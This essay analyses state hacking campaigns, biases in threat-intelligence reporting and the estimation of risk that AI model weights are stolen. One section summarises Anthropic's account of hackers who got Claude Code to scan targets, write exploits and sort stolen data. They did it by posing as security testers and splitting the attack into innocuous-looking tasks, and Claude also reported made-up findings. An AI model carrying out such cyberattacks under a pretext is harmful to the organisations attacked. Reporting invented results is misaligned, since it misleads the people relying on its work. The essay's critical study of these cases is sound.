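Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, says that Volt Typhoon infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. But The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which summarises several press reports, says that the hundreds of victims Lumen notified included universities and IT firms. Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, with a heavy focus on Hawaii, California and Texas.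 Lumen thinks these locations suggest that the group was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific.

*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the group had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Lumen's lead researcher warned that his findings were not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", because the hackers set up and took down their connections every day. The true number of victims could therefore be higher.

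### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's best-known victims are at least nine American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The break-ins came to light in 2024. The hackers had been active around the world since at least 2021, according to *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that helps to protect civilian networks.

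The hackers were after communications. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that, according to a White House official, they recorded the calls of "very senior" American political figures. They also targeted the phones of politicians including Donald Trump, then a candidate for president. According to the joint advisory, data from telephone companies, hotels and transport firms could together let Chinese intelligence follow people's messages and movements around the world. The group also spent almost a year inside the networks of state National Guards.

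Agencies from 13 countries signed the advisory, which links the operations to at least three named Chinese companies that sell services to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. These countries share intelligence, so their signatures are not 13 independent confirmations. The advisory lists technical traces that network owners can look for in their own records, so people outside government can check part of it. It says that the activity only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, and that investigators still know too little about how the hackers first got in.

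The official count of victims grew quickly. By September 2025 the FBI was warning of victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*. Comparing that figure with the earlier count of nine American companies exaggerates the growth, because the later figure counts countries and covers many kinds of organisation. Some of the increase probably came from investigators looking in more places, and some from new break-ins.

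A possible new break-in that came to light in December 2025 involved the email accounts of staff on several House committees, including the one on China. Singh (2026), in *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*, writes that China had hacked the accounts, but a person familiar with the matter said it was unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the emails.

Salt Typhoon seems to have been most active in Latin America in 2026. TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon spotted probing Latin American orgs with SparroWocky backdoor* reports that the security company ESET placed about 90 per cent of the group's recent activity there. ESET can count only the activity it sees, so this is weak evidence that the hackers have left American networks.

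That August, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies still had equipment and network links in the United States despite official efforts to remove them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners know nothing about its contents, so the route alone doesn't show that the company helped the hackers.

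### A warning that officials withheld

The best evidence that state operations were underestimated comes from inside the American government. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a report that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022. It called the state of the country's telephone networks "perilous" and said few people understood how easily someone abroad could break into them. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress, and did not address its findings.

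Senator Ron Wyden, who had pushed for the report's release, says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the Salt Typhoon break-ins. He probably claims too much, because the hackers were already active by 2021. Two former officials also told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old telephone signalling system that was one of the weaknesses in the report. One of them said the hackers had used it only for some early reconnaissance. Publication might still have led the companies to fix other weaknesses. The joint advisory says the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day.

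The telephone companies were slow to improve their defences largely because of the cost, according to Singh's account of a Financial Times report. Friedman's theory about concentrated costs predicts this.

### How well the sceptics' expectations held up

The sceptics have been right so far about destruction. None of the three operations has caused a known blackout or loss of phone service, although Volt Typhoon apparently had years to try. But if China wants that access for a war over Taiwan, its restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of what it would do once a war began. Some states are also less restrained. Dragos attributed cyberattacks against Poland's power grid in December 2025 to a group that overlaps with Russia's Sandworm.

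Gartzke's "use and lose" argument held up less well. The United States exposed Volt Typhoon in 2023, published advice on detecting it and seized part of its equipment, but the group was still breaking into American networks in 2026. It had lost some routes into those networks and found others. The argument is much weaker when applied to an organisation that can keep finding new flaws.

Sceptics also underestimated how far hackers might already have got into infrastructure. The findings on Volt Typhoon reach back only to about 2019, so they don't confirm the 2009 newspaper story about hackers in the power grid. But they do show that by about 2019, anyone who took the lack of public evidence as a sign that utilities were free of foreign hackers was wrong, though they couldn't have known it.

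It is harder to judge whether sceptics underestimated the size of Salt Typhoon's campaign. Valeriano and Maness found that states mostly acted against regional rivals, whereas Salt Typhoon's campaign reached more than 80 countries. However, they had collected incidents between rival states, so their data could not have revealed a campaign against everyone else. Their finding was reasonable for the cases they studied, but it was a poor guide to how widely a state might spy.

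The sceptics' earlier work also contains two good replies. A plan to delay American troops during a war over Taiwan would fit Gartzke's view that cyberattacks mainly support conventional force. The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, one of Maschmeyer's cases, shows that long preparation does not guarantee much damage. Volt Typhoon's five years of access are therefore good evidence of its patience but much weaker evidence that it could cause a power cut lasting weeks.

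### China's denials and an American correction

China denies the accusations. After the reports about congressional email, an embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called them "unfounded speculation" and said the United States was using cybersecurity to slander China. His statement, as Singh quotes it, includes no other explanation for the break-ins and no evidence against the American account. This makes the denial weak evidence against an advisory whose technical traces other people can check.

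American officials do sometimes overstate these cases. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains from QTFY, another group that it says works for the Chinese state, and listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the victims. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets" because the FBI had said in a sworn statement that only some of the agencies had been compromised (Hindustan Times, *US revises China-linked hacking claims, says agencies were only targets*). NASA had kept the hackers out by fixing the flaw they tried to use.

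The correction narrowed the accusation but did not withdraw it. The sworn statement still says that in September 2024 the hackers breached three Energy Department national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and two other organisations. The FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. An outsider who counted only public cases might have missed the group for seven years and then overcounted its victims until the correction came two days later.

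### Why people expected too little

Two decades of argument about a cyber Pearl Harbor encouraged both alarmists and sceptics to look for explosions and blackouts, which made it easy to treat hackers who broke nothing as a lesser problem. The same habit could lead someone to dismiss AI theft because no AI company has suffered a dramatic attack.

The victims of these operations also included a leading security company, nine federal agencies and the largest American telephone companies, although people had assumed that such important organisations could protect themselves. Salt Typhoon did not need unusual methods, because its victims had left known weaknesses unfixed. An AI company that says it invests heavily in protection, as OpenAI did in reply to a report of poor security, has therefore given only weak evidence that its weights are safe. It would be much stronger evidence if outside testers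 had tried to reach the weights and failed.

Sceptics also wrongly assumed that a break-in ends when someone discovers it. Volt Typhoon had started on its next hidden network before the FBI seized the old one. An AI company that says it has dealt with an intruder by locking him out would be more convincing if it had also spent months looking for other ways he could return.

CISA's handling of the 2022 report shows that the US government can keep quiet about a weakness at home even while it publicly warns about Chinese hackers. Many critics of threat inflation expect officials to err towards alarm instead. A secret file on AI security might contain worse news than officials have published, or it might contain very little, so secrecy alone is not a reason to believe the worst.

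These three cases are famous because they surprised people, so they can't be used to estimate how often sceptics are wrong. They also aren't evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model. A telephone company has to run thousands of devices that connect to the outside world, while an AI company may be able to keep its weights on far fewer machines and watch them more closely. Whether an AI company does so can't be inferred from the telephone companies' record and requires evidence about that AI company.

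## What threat-intelligence companies choose to publish

Much of what the public knows about Volt Typhoon came from companies such as Microsoft and Dragos, which sell protection against hackers. Threat-intelligence vendors sell information about hackers and publish some of it for free. Their free reports may be accurate, but they cover only the incidents that the vendor could see and wanted to write about. A tally of who hacks whom based on these reports therefore also reflects what vendors could see and chose to publish.

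### From a customer's network to a headline

As with FireEye, what a vendor sees depends mostly on its customers. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) reports that Bouwman and colleagues found almost no overlap between the technical clues that two leading vendors supplied about 22 hacking groups. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) puts the overlap at 2.5 to 4 per cent and takes this as a sign that paid services add little coverage. The low overlap seems to suggest the opposite, since two vendors that rarely find the same clues are probably each missing a lot.

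Analysts have to decide which alerts deserve days of work. An analyst who has studied a Chinese group for years will recognise its tools in a new case, while the work of an unfamiliar group may look like ordinary crime. Past reports therefore influence which hackers later reports describe.

Threat-intelligence companies keep most of their findings private. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) explain in *A tale of two cybers* that vendors sell custom protection and private reports, and advertise both with free public reports. Buyers can't easily measure how well a security company protects its customers. A detailed account of a sophisticated attack helps persuade them, because analysts who understand such an attack can presumably stop one. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the vendor Kaspersky, wrote that such reports were intended as "a PR-coup".

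The three authors drew on public statements, earlier research and one interview with a vendor's researcher, and concluded that vendors prefer to publish cases with an unusual method, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. The customer's wishes probably matter too. The theft of an AI company's model weights would be an ideal subject for a report, but the company might oppose publication more strongly than any other client.

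Each vendor has its own system for naming hackers. Trend Micro uses the name Pawn Storm for the Russian group that many other companies call APT28, so a careless reader could count one group twice. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how far hackers' behaviour identifies them, tried to match up the names and warned that some of its matches might still be wrong. Vendors also hesitate to blame governments, which may retaliate. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay found that only about half the vendor reports they studied linked an operation to a particular state.

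Journalists, officials and scholars repeat the companies' reports. Lindsay's sceptical study of Stuxnet, for example, relied mainly on vendors' analyses. The sceptics' case against cyberwar therefore depends partly on the same selected evidence as the warnings they criticise.

### What 629 reports left out

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by vendors and 71 by independent research centres. They included only reports that discussed a digital threat aimed at particular targets. For each report, they recorded where the victims were and which government, if any, it blamed. They also recorded whether civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, was the main subject, a secondary subject or mentioned only in passing.

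Civil society appeared in 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13 per cent. It was the main subject of 22, a secondary subject of 30, and was mentioned only in passing in the other 30. Only eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Yet Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the servers behind such spyware to 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

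When vendors named who had attacked civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 88 per cent of cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Vendors reported almost nothing from Africa or South America.

The 13 per cent figure can't establish a bias by itself, because nobody knows the true share of attacks that hit civil society. The independent reports can't supply that share, since their authors deliberately study civil society, as Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which produced all three investigations they used as case studies. But the comparison does show that vendors did not report many attacks.

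The case studies are better evidence because they compare what vendors and Citizen Lab wrote about the same hackers. In the operation that Citizen Lab called Tainted Leaks, hackers stole the emails of David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and added false information before leaking them. The evidence pointed to APT28, a group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in the wider campaign, and governments 24 per cent. The vendor SecureWorks found that civil society made up 36 per cent of the targets in another APT28 campaign.

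Of the 57 reports that vendors published on APT28, 15 (26 per cent) mentioned civil society, but only two made it a priority. The 26 per cent isn't obviously too low compared with the shares of APT28's targets that were in civil society. But if vendors had chosen each report's main subject in proportion to those shares, between about 12 and 20 reports would have prioritised civil society. One report said in passing that the hackers had allegedly altered documents before leaking them, and none examined the technique.

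Spying on a Budget, a Citizen Lab report, describes hackers who sent simple phishing emails to Tibetan activists in an operation that Citizen Lab estimated cost about 1,000 dollars. No vendor reported on it, before or after Citizen Lab did. Six months later, the vendor Recorded Future described another campaign against Tibetans by the same hackers, whose methods had become more sophisticated.

In the last case, Familiar Feeling, a group known as Tropic Trooper targeted Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. None of the five vendor reports on the group mentioned civil society, yet Trend Micro's list of technical traces included an internet address containing the word "tibetnews". The company therefore had a clue that the hackers were targeting Tibetans but didn't discuss it. Its analysts may have missed the clue or thought it unimportant, and the three authors accept that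 they have no conclusive proof of bias.

They describe the vendors' failures as ones of "omission rather than commission" and don't accuse anyone of inventing attacks. But selective reporting can mislead even when every report is true. Someone who relied on vendors' reports would probably overestimate how sophisticated most hacking is and how much of it comes from America's rivals, and underestimate cheap spying on dissidents, including China's spying on Tibetans.

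The gap may have narrowed since 2018. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites a Microsoft finding that charities, other non-governmental organisations and think tanks were the second most common targets of state-sponsored hackers in 2023, after the information technology sector.

### Mandiant's report on APT1

Mandiant's 2013 report on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which the company called APT1, was good evidence as well as good advertising. Vendors like to publish cases such as this one, of a foreign army stealing from rich businesses, and the report brought Mandiant a great deal of attention.

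But Mandiant also published a long list of technical traces that other companies could use to search their networks for the same hackers. The following year, the United States charged five Chinese officers. An indictment is only an accusation, and the prosecutors had presumably read Mandiant's report, so the charges were not fully independent confirmation. They still made it harder to dismiss the report's central claim, that the Chinese army was stealing from companies, as a sales pitch.

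### How a survey became a trillion dollars

Vendors' estimates of what hacking costs can be far weaker than their accounts of particular break-ins. In 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that businesses had lost more than $1 trillion in intellectual property to data theft and cybercrime. It had surveyed companies and hired Purdue University researchers to analyse the answers.

Techdirt's *The Stats Used To Support Cybercrime 'Threats' Just As Bogus* notes that the figure appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report itself. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who had worked on the study, said he would have objected if he had known about the number, and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal". Eugene Spafford of Purdue told ProPublica, which investigated the figure in 2012, that he was "really kind of appalled" to see it in news reports, but McAfee stood by it.

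President Obama used the trillion-dollar figure in a 2009 speech on cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek. Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, who sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, also cited it. Panetta later asked Congress to pass their bill.

In 2012 General Keith Alexander, who ran both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, said that cyberattacks were causing "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". *Does Cybercrime Really Cost $1 Trillion?* (2012), a copy of the opening of ProPublica's article, reports that he cited McAfee's $1 trillion estimate as the global cost of cybercrime. McAfee's headline had been about the narrower category of stolen intellectual property. Alexander also credited the vendor Symantec with an estimate that American companies lost $250 billion a year to intellectual property theft. Symantec had mentioned that number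 in a report but had not produced it, and ProPublica could not find out who had.

Surveys of losses are unreliable because a few answers can determine the total. Slashdot relays an example from Microsoft researchers in which one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. That averages $50 per respondent, which becomes a national loss of $10 billion when multiplied by a population of 200 million. If that one person exaggerated, the national estimate is inflated too. Surveys of companies have the same problem, especially when they ask companies to value stolen designs.

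In 2013 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank behind the 2008 commission, estimated that cybercrime cost the United States between $20 billion and $140 billion a year. McAfee paid for the study, to its credit, since the result undercut the company's own 2009 estimate of $1 trillion. The Verge's *Cybercrime said to cost US $140 billion, radically less than previous estimates* compared the two figures as if both were American losses. Alexander had called the trillion global, so the real reduction may have been smaller. International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* attributed the 2009 estimate to the think tank, which had in fact criticised it.

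McAfee's estimates of the cost of cybercrime changed repeatedly. *Cybercrime as a Tax on the Internet Economy* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a 2014 McAfee report, which claimed that cybercrime took 15 to 20 per cent of the $2 trillion to $3 trillion that the internet generated each year, or between $300 billion and $600 billion. McAfee later returned to an estimate of $1 trillion, based on a survey of 1,500 companies, according to Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm that had itself predicted annual costs of $6 trillion by 2021.

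The true losses could still be large. Spafford told Communications of the ACM that a company might not notice a theft, or might count only the cost of cleaning up, and then see its own work in a foreign competitor's product a year later. But Alexander claimed a transfer of wealth, which requires somebody to gain what the victim loses. Money spent on repairing computers doesn't go to the thief.

### AI companies start publishing

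AI developers have become a new kind of threat-intelligence publisher. SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* points out that they can watch hackers use their models, sometimes before an attack begins. An ordinary vendor usually reconstructs what the hackers did from traces on a victim's network. An AI company can read the hackers' requests to its model, but it sees much less of what happened to the victim.

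The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that seemed harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions".

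Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but that depends on what counts as work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human contributed less than 15 per cent of the total time. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the attack had happened "without substantial human intervention", but Jacob Klein, who leads its threat-intelligence team, gave a different impression in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hardest part had been building the system that gave Claude its tasks, which people did beforehand. He thought the operation would have needed about ten people without AI, and he called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

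### What outside researchers said was missing

Researchers mainly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as those Mandiant had listed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted this with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage in which several governments included detailed indicators. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the hackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. The Stack noted that a month earlier, the vendor Volexity had included indicators when it described suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

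Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she said that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. Anthropic reported that Claude's output included made-up findings and claims to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A successful theft recorded in that output is therefore weak evidence for a count of victims unless someone has checked it with the victim.

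Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models "regulated out of existence". Meta had released open models that competed with Anthropic's models, so he had an interest in the argument too.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. He said the attribution to China rested on infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and on targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

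Private sharing may have protected many networks, but it left outsiders unable to test the attribution or the number of victims. Activity during office hours is weak evidence for the attribution, because it is easy to fake and several countries share the same time zones. The overlap with known groups would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic had published it.

One reason to believe the basic story is that Anthropic was admitting that hackers had tricked its own product, which a company would be unlikely to invent. But the admission also advertised how capable the product was. Somebody likely used Claude in a real hacking campaign, and it is plausible but unverified that the Chinese state was behind it. Klein's own description did not fully support the claim that the attack needed little human help.

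### The report reaches Congress

Some retellings of the report made it more alarming. Anthropic had written that the hackers tried to enter about 30 organisations around the world. CyberScoop described a claim that they had used Claude to "breach at least 30". *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article for the security training company SANS, referred to about 30 American targets. Anthropic also made an error in its online summary, which said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

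Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) sent Anthropic a letter that repeated the company's findings and asked it to testify. Members focused on the report at the hearing on 17 December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Readers could later mistake a congressional record of Anthropic's findings for independent confirmation, as happened with the 2009 newspaper article about hackers in the power grid.

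### Anthropic's later reports

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over a year. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They selected accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing, but a changing share within a selected group can't establish that.

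Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) answers some of the earlier criticism. It includes indicators of compromise and describes Russian-speaking hackers who used AI to rebuild their malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic says that in July Microsoft described how the same group attacks guests on hotel Wi-Fi, so readers can compare the two accounts. The report also says that many kinds of hackers now use the methods of GTG-1002. If so, critics who thought the 2025 report exaggerated what AI could do at least underestimated what was coming, although this evidence comes from the same company.

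Anthropic says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are or what share come from China. The report also accuses Chinese competitors of copying Anthropic's models. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report, according to WDBO (2026).

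## Capability is not intent

Readers of a security company's account of a break-in usually learn much more about what the hackers could do than about what their government wanted. Capability is what an adversary could do, and intent is what it wants or has decided to do. Warnings about the theft of AI models often present evidence of one as if it established both.

### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published a formula for how governments judge one another:

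Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Vandepeer found in *Rethinking Threat* (2011) that intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia reasoned this way long before Singer wrote it down, and continued to for five decades afterwards. Greenhough recalls in *The origin of threat assessment* that defence analysts widely accepted a shorter version, "threat = capability x intent".

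The shorter version leaves out "perception" and "estimated". Singer was describing what a government believes about a rival's capability and intent, and it can be wrong about both.

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat disappears if either is zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. But as Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat went away because the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent ended. She says the threat fell to zero, which is too strong, since Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal. Still, the perceived danger fell a long way while most of the weapons remained.

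Vandepeer thinks the formula is too simple for terrorists and other non-state groups. The formula also leaves out the victim, even though a state's capability to steal model weights depends partly on how well the AI company guards them.

### Why analysts drift towards capability

Analysts can count tanks and missiles, but they can't see what a foreign leader intends, and the leader may not have decided yet. In a 2013 article, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged those of the Soviet Union. In all three cases, intelligence agencies inferred intentions largely from the size and growth of the other side's forces. She thinks they did so because they spent most of their effort tracking weapons and relied on what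 they knew best.

American estimators sometimes reasoned in a circle. They assumed certain Soviet intentions when projecting Soviet forces, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. Kaufmann says officials later did much the same with Iraq.

Inferring intent from capability can also lead people to underestimate a threat. Britain's military chiefs believed that Germany would not choose to fight Britain until its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they calculated that the forces would not be ready before January 1942. The war began in September 1939. British politicians relied heavily instead on their personal impressions of Hitler and his private promises to them, and this method worked no better.

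A state's hacking skill is much harder to measure than its number of tanks. According to a Lawfare discussion of work by the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan, states often know neither what a rival's hackers can do nor what the rival wants. When investigators do see a break-in, it is tempting to infer both the hackers' skill and the rival's purpose from it.

### Three faulty inferences

A state will not necessarily do something just because it can. Singer noted that Britain had formidable armed forces but was no threat to the United States. Forty years later Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, observed that British and French missiles could destroy several dozen American cities, yet American warning officers spent no time worrying about it. Likewise, someone who proves that a foreign intelligence service could break into an AI company has shown only that theft is possible. The service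 may have more urgent work for its best hackers, or its country's companies may be able to get what they need without stealing.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a state can get something because it wants it. Soviet leaders presumably wanted a large missile force in 1961, but they had only four ICBM launchers. A government may badly want a frontier model but have no spy inside the company that built it and no way to copy very large files unnoticed.

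It is also a mistake to assume that a state's purpose is obvious once its hackers have gained access to a network. This is the hardest of these mistakes to avoid, because the break-in is real and the victim has good reason to be alarmed.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another state, which then feels it has to respond. An ISSF roundtable traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan applies it to hacking. He argues that two states that mean each other no harm but don't trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

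In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan said that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to find out who they were and how they worked, then used what it learned to improve its defences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how the National Security Agency got into the computers that Chinese hackers used for break-ins and found information on past victims and future targets. If the Chinese had discovered the intrusion, they might have thought the United States was preparing an attack.

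The same access can serve several purposes. A state that wants the option of attacking a network in a crisis usually has to break in beforehand, and until it attacks, its hackers may look like ordinary spies. They may also have no fixed purpose yet, or their government may change its mind. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, even one made for defensive purposes. The victim is therefore right to expel the intruders without waiting to learn their motive, but needs more evidence before announcing one.

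Suppose an AI company finds that a foreign intelligence service has hacked an employee's laptop. The service might want the model weights, algorithmic secrets, or the conversations that officials or dissidents have had with the company's chatbot, or it might want to spoil a training run. AI companies such as Anthropic also investigate state hackers and publish reports about them, so the service might only want to know which of its operations the company has noticed. That would be close to what the Americans did to the Chinese hackers.

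What intruders do after they break in can help reveal their intent. They are much more likely to have wanted the model weights if they searched for the machines that store them than if they went straight to the customer records. Investigators reasoned similarly about Volt Typhoon, which stayed for years inside utilities that had few secrets worth stealing.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a certain state wants one AI developer's weights this year. If it wants them, there is a 0.5 chance that it makes a serious attempt to steal them. If it makes a serious attempt, there is a 0.3 chance that it succeeds. The numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

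0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

The chance of a theft is 12 per cent. Someone who reports only the chance that the state's hackers would succeed if they tried will say 30 per cent, which is 2.5 times the chance of a theft. That may be an honest answer to whether the hackers could do it, but listeners may not notice that it assumes they try. Someone who reports only the chance that the state wants the weights will say 80 per cent, which is nearly seven times the chance of a theft.

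New evidence can change which figure applies. If the company catches the state making a serious attempt to steal the weights, it knows that the state wants them and is trying to get them. The chance that this attempt succeeds is then 0.3, unless catching it early helps the company stop it.

The 12 per cent also covers only one developer. Suppose the state wants either all of five similar developers' weights or none of them, and whether it tries and succeeds at one company has no bearing on the others. The chance that it steals weights from at least one of the five is then about 45 per cent, so the country faces a much larger risk than any single company does.

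Multiplying the three probabilities gives the right answer only if each is estimated on the assumption that the previous step has happened. An expert asked how likely a serious attempt is this year should answer 0.4, which already allows for the chance that the state doesn't want the weights. Multiplying that again by 0.8, the chance that the state does want them, gives a risk of 9.6 per cent, which is too low.

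The state's decision to try may also depend on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the developer's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong this year, and that an attempt would succeed half the time against weak defences and a tenth of the time against strong ones. The average chance of success is still 0.3. The table shows how the risk depends on the conditions under which a state that wants the weights would try to steal them. In every row, such a state still has an overall 0.5 chance of trying.

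| When the state tries | Chance of an attempt if defences are weak | Chance of an attempt if defences are strong | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the defences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Mostly when defences are weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.4% |
| Mostly when defences are strong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.6% |

The middle row probably describes a state that scouts its target first. ASIO, Australia's security service, has defined intent to include an adversary's confidence in its own capacity to cause harm. The bottom row could apply if the developer tightens security whenever it has an especially valuable model, which is also when a state would most want to steal from it. All three rows have the same averages, but the highest risk is more than three times the lowest.

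A sceptic can misuse the same method by adding steps. Dividing a theft into getting into the network, finding the weights and copying them out, and giving each step a 0.5 chance, makes success look only 12.5 per cent likely. But hackers good enough to get in are probably better than average at the later steps. If each of those has a 0.8 chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of success is 32 per cent.

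### What would show an intent to steal weights

The best evidence of intent is something that would be unlikely to happen if the state did not want the weights. A document from an intelligence service ordering its hackers to get them would be very strong evidence, as would a contract to pay a hacking company for them, but outsiders seldom see such documents.

Attempts to recruit insiders can be strong evidence of intent to steal a model. If a foreign intelligence officer offers money to an engineer who has access to the model's weights, and asks about that access, there are few innocent explanations. A job offer from a foreign AI company is much weaker evidence, because AI companies everywhere compete for engineers.

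Hackers who return to the servers holding the weights after the company has locked them out spend time and risk exposing their tools, which makes repeated targeting useful evidence of intent. Many scholars of international relations believe that actions requiring sacrifice or risk reveal more about a state's intentions than easy ones, since a state with harmless aims has less reason to take them. But Yarhi-Milo found that officials often disagreed about what such actions meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed President Carter's view of Soviet intentions, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Anyone judging claims about AI theft would benefit from deciding beforehand what evidence would change their mind.

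A national AI strategy is weaker evidence of intent. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes a 2025 American intelligence assessment that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A government with that goal has a motive to steal weights, but it could also train engineers, build data centres and buy chips. The strategy makes it somewhat more likely that China wants the weights, but it is little evidence of whether China will seriously try to steal them.

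An example with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that a state wants the weights. If 90 per cent of states that want them have an AI strategy, and so do 80 per cent of those that don't, learning that this state has one raises the probability to only 53 per cent. Now suppose that a state's hackers keep returning to the weight servers in 40 per cent of cases where the state wants the weights and 1 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Seeing them do so raises the probability from 50 to about 98 per cent.

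General hacking skill affects the chance that an attempt to steal frontier AI would succeed, but it is poor evidence of intent. An intelligence service that has learned to break into telephone companies to record calls has that skill whether or not it is interested in stealing AI.

Evidence of intent also has to show who intends to take what. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts that were collecting Claude's outputs, others replaced them within hours, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. This is strong evidence that somebody was determined to get the outputs, but much weaker evidence that the same people would try to break in and copy the weights, or that a government had told them to.

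### The case for planning around capability

Defenders have a good reason to give capability more weight than intent. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that leaders change their minds, and that even sincere leaders can't bind their successors. According to Lawfare's account of the traditional argument, it may be too late to respond by the time a rival's aims are clear. A government could decide in an afternoon to steal a model's weights, while a developer might need years to rebuild its systems to keep that government out.

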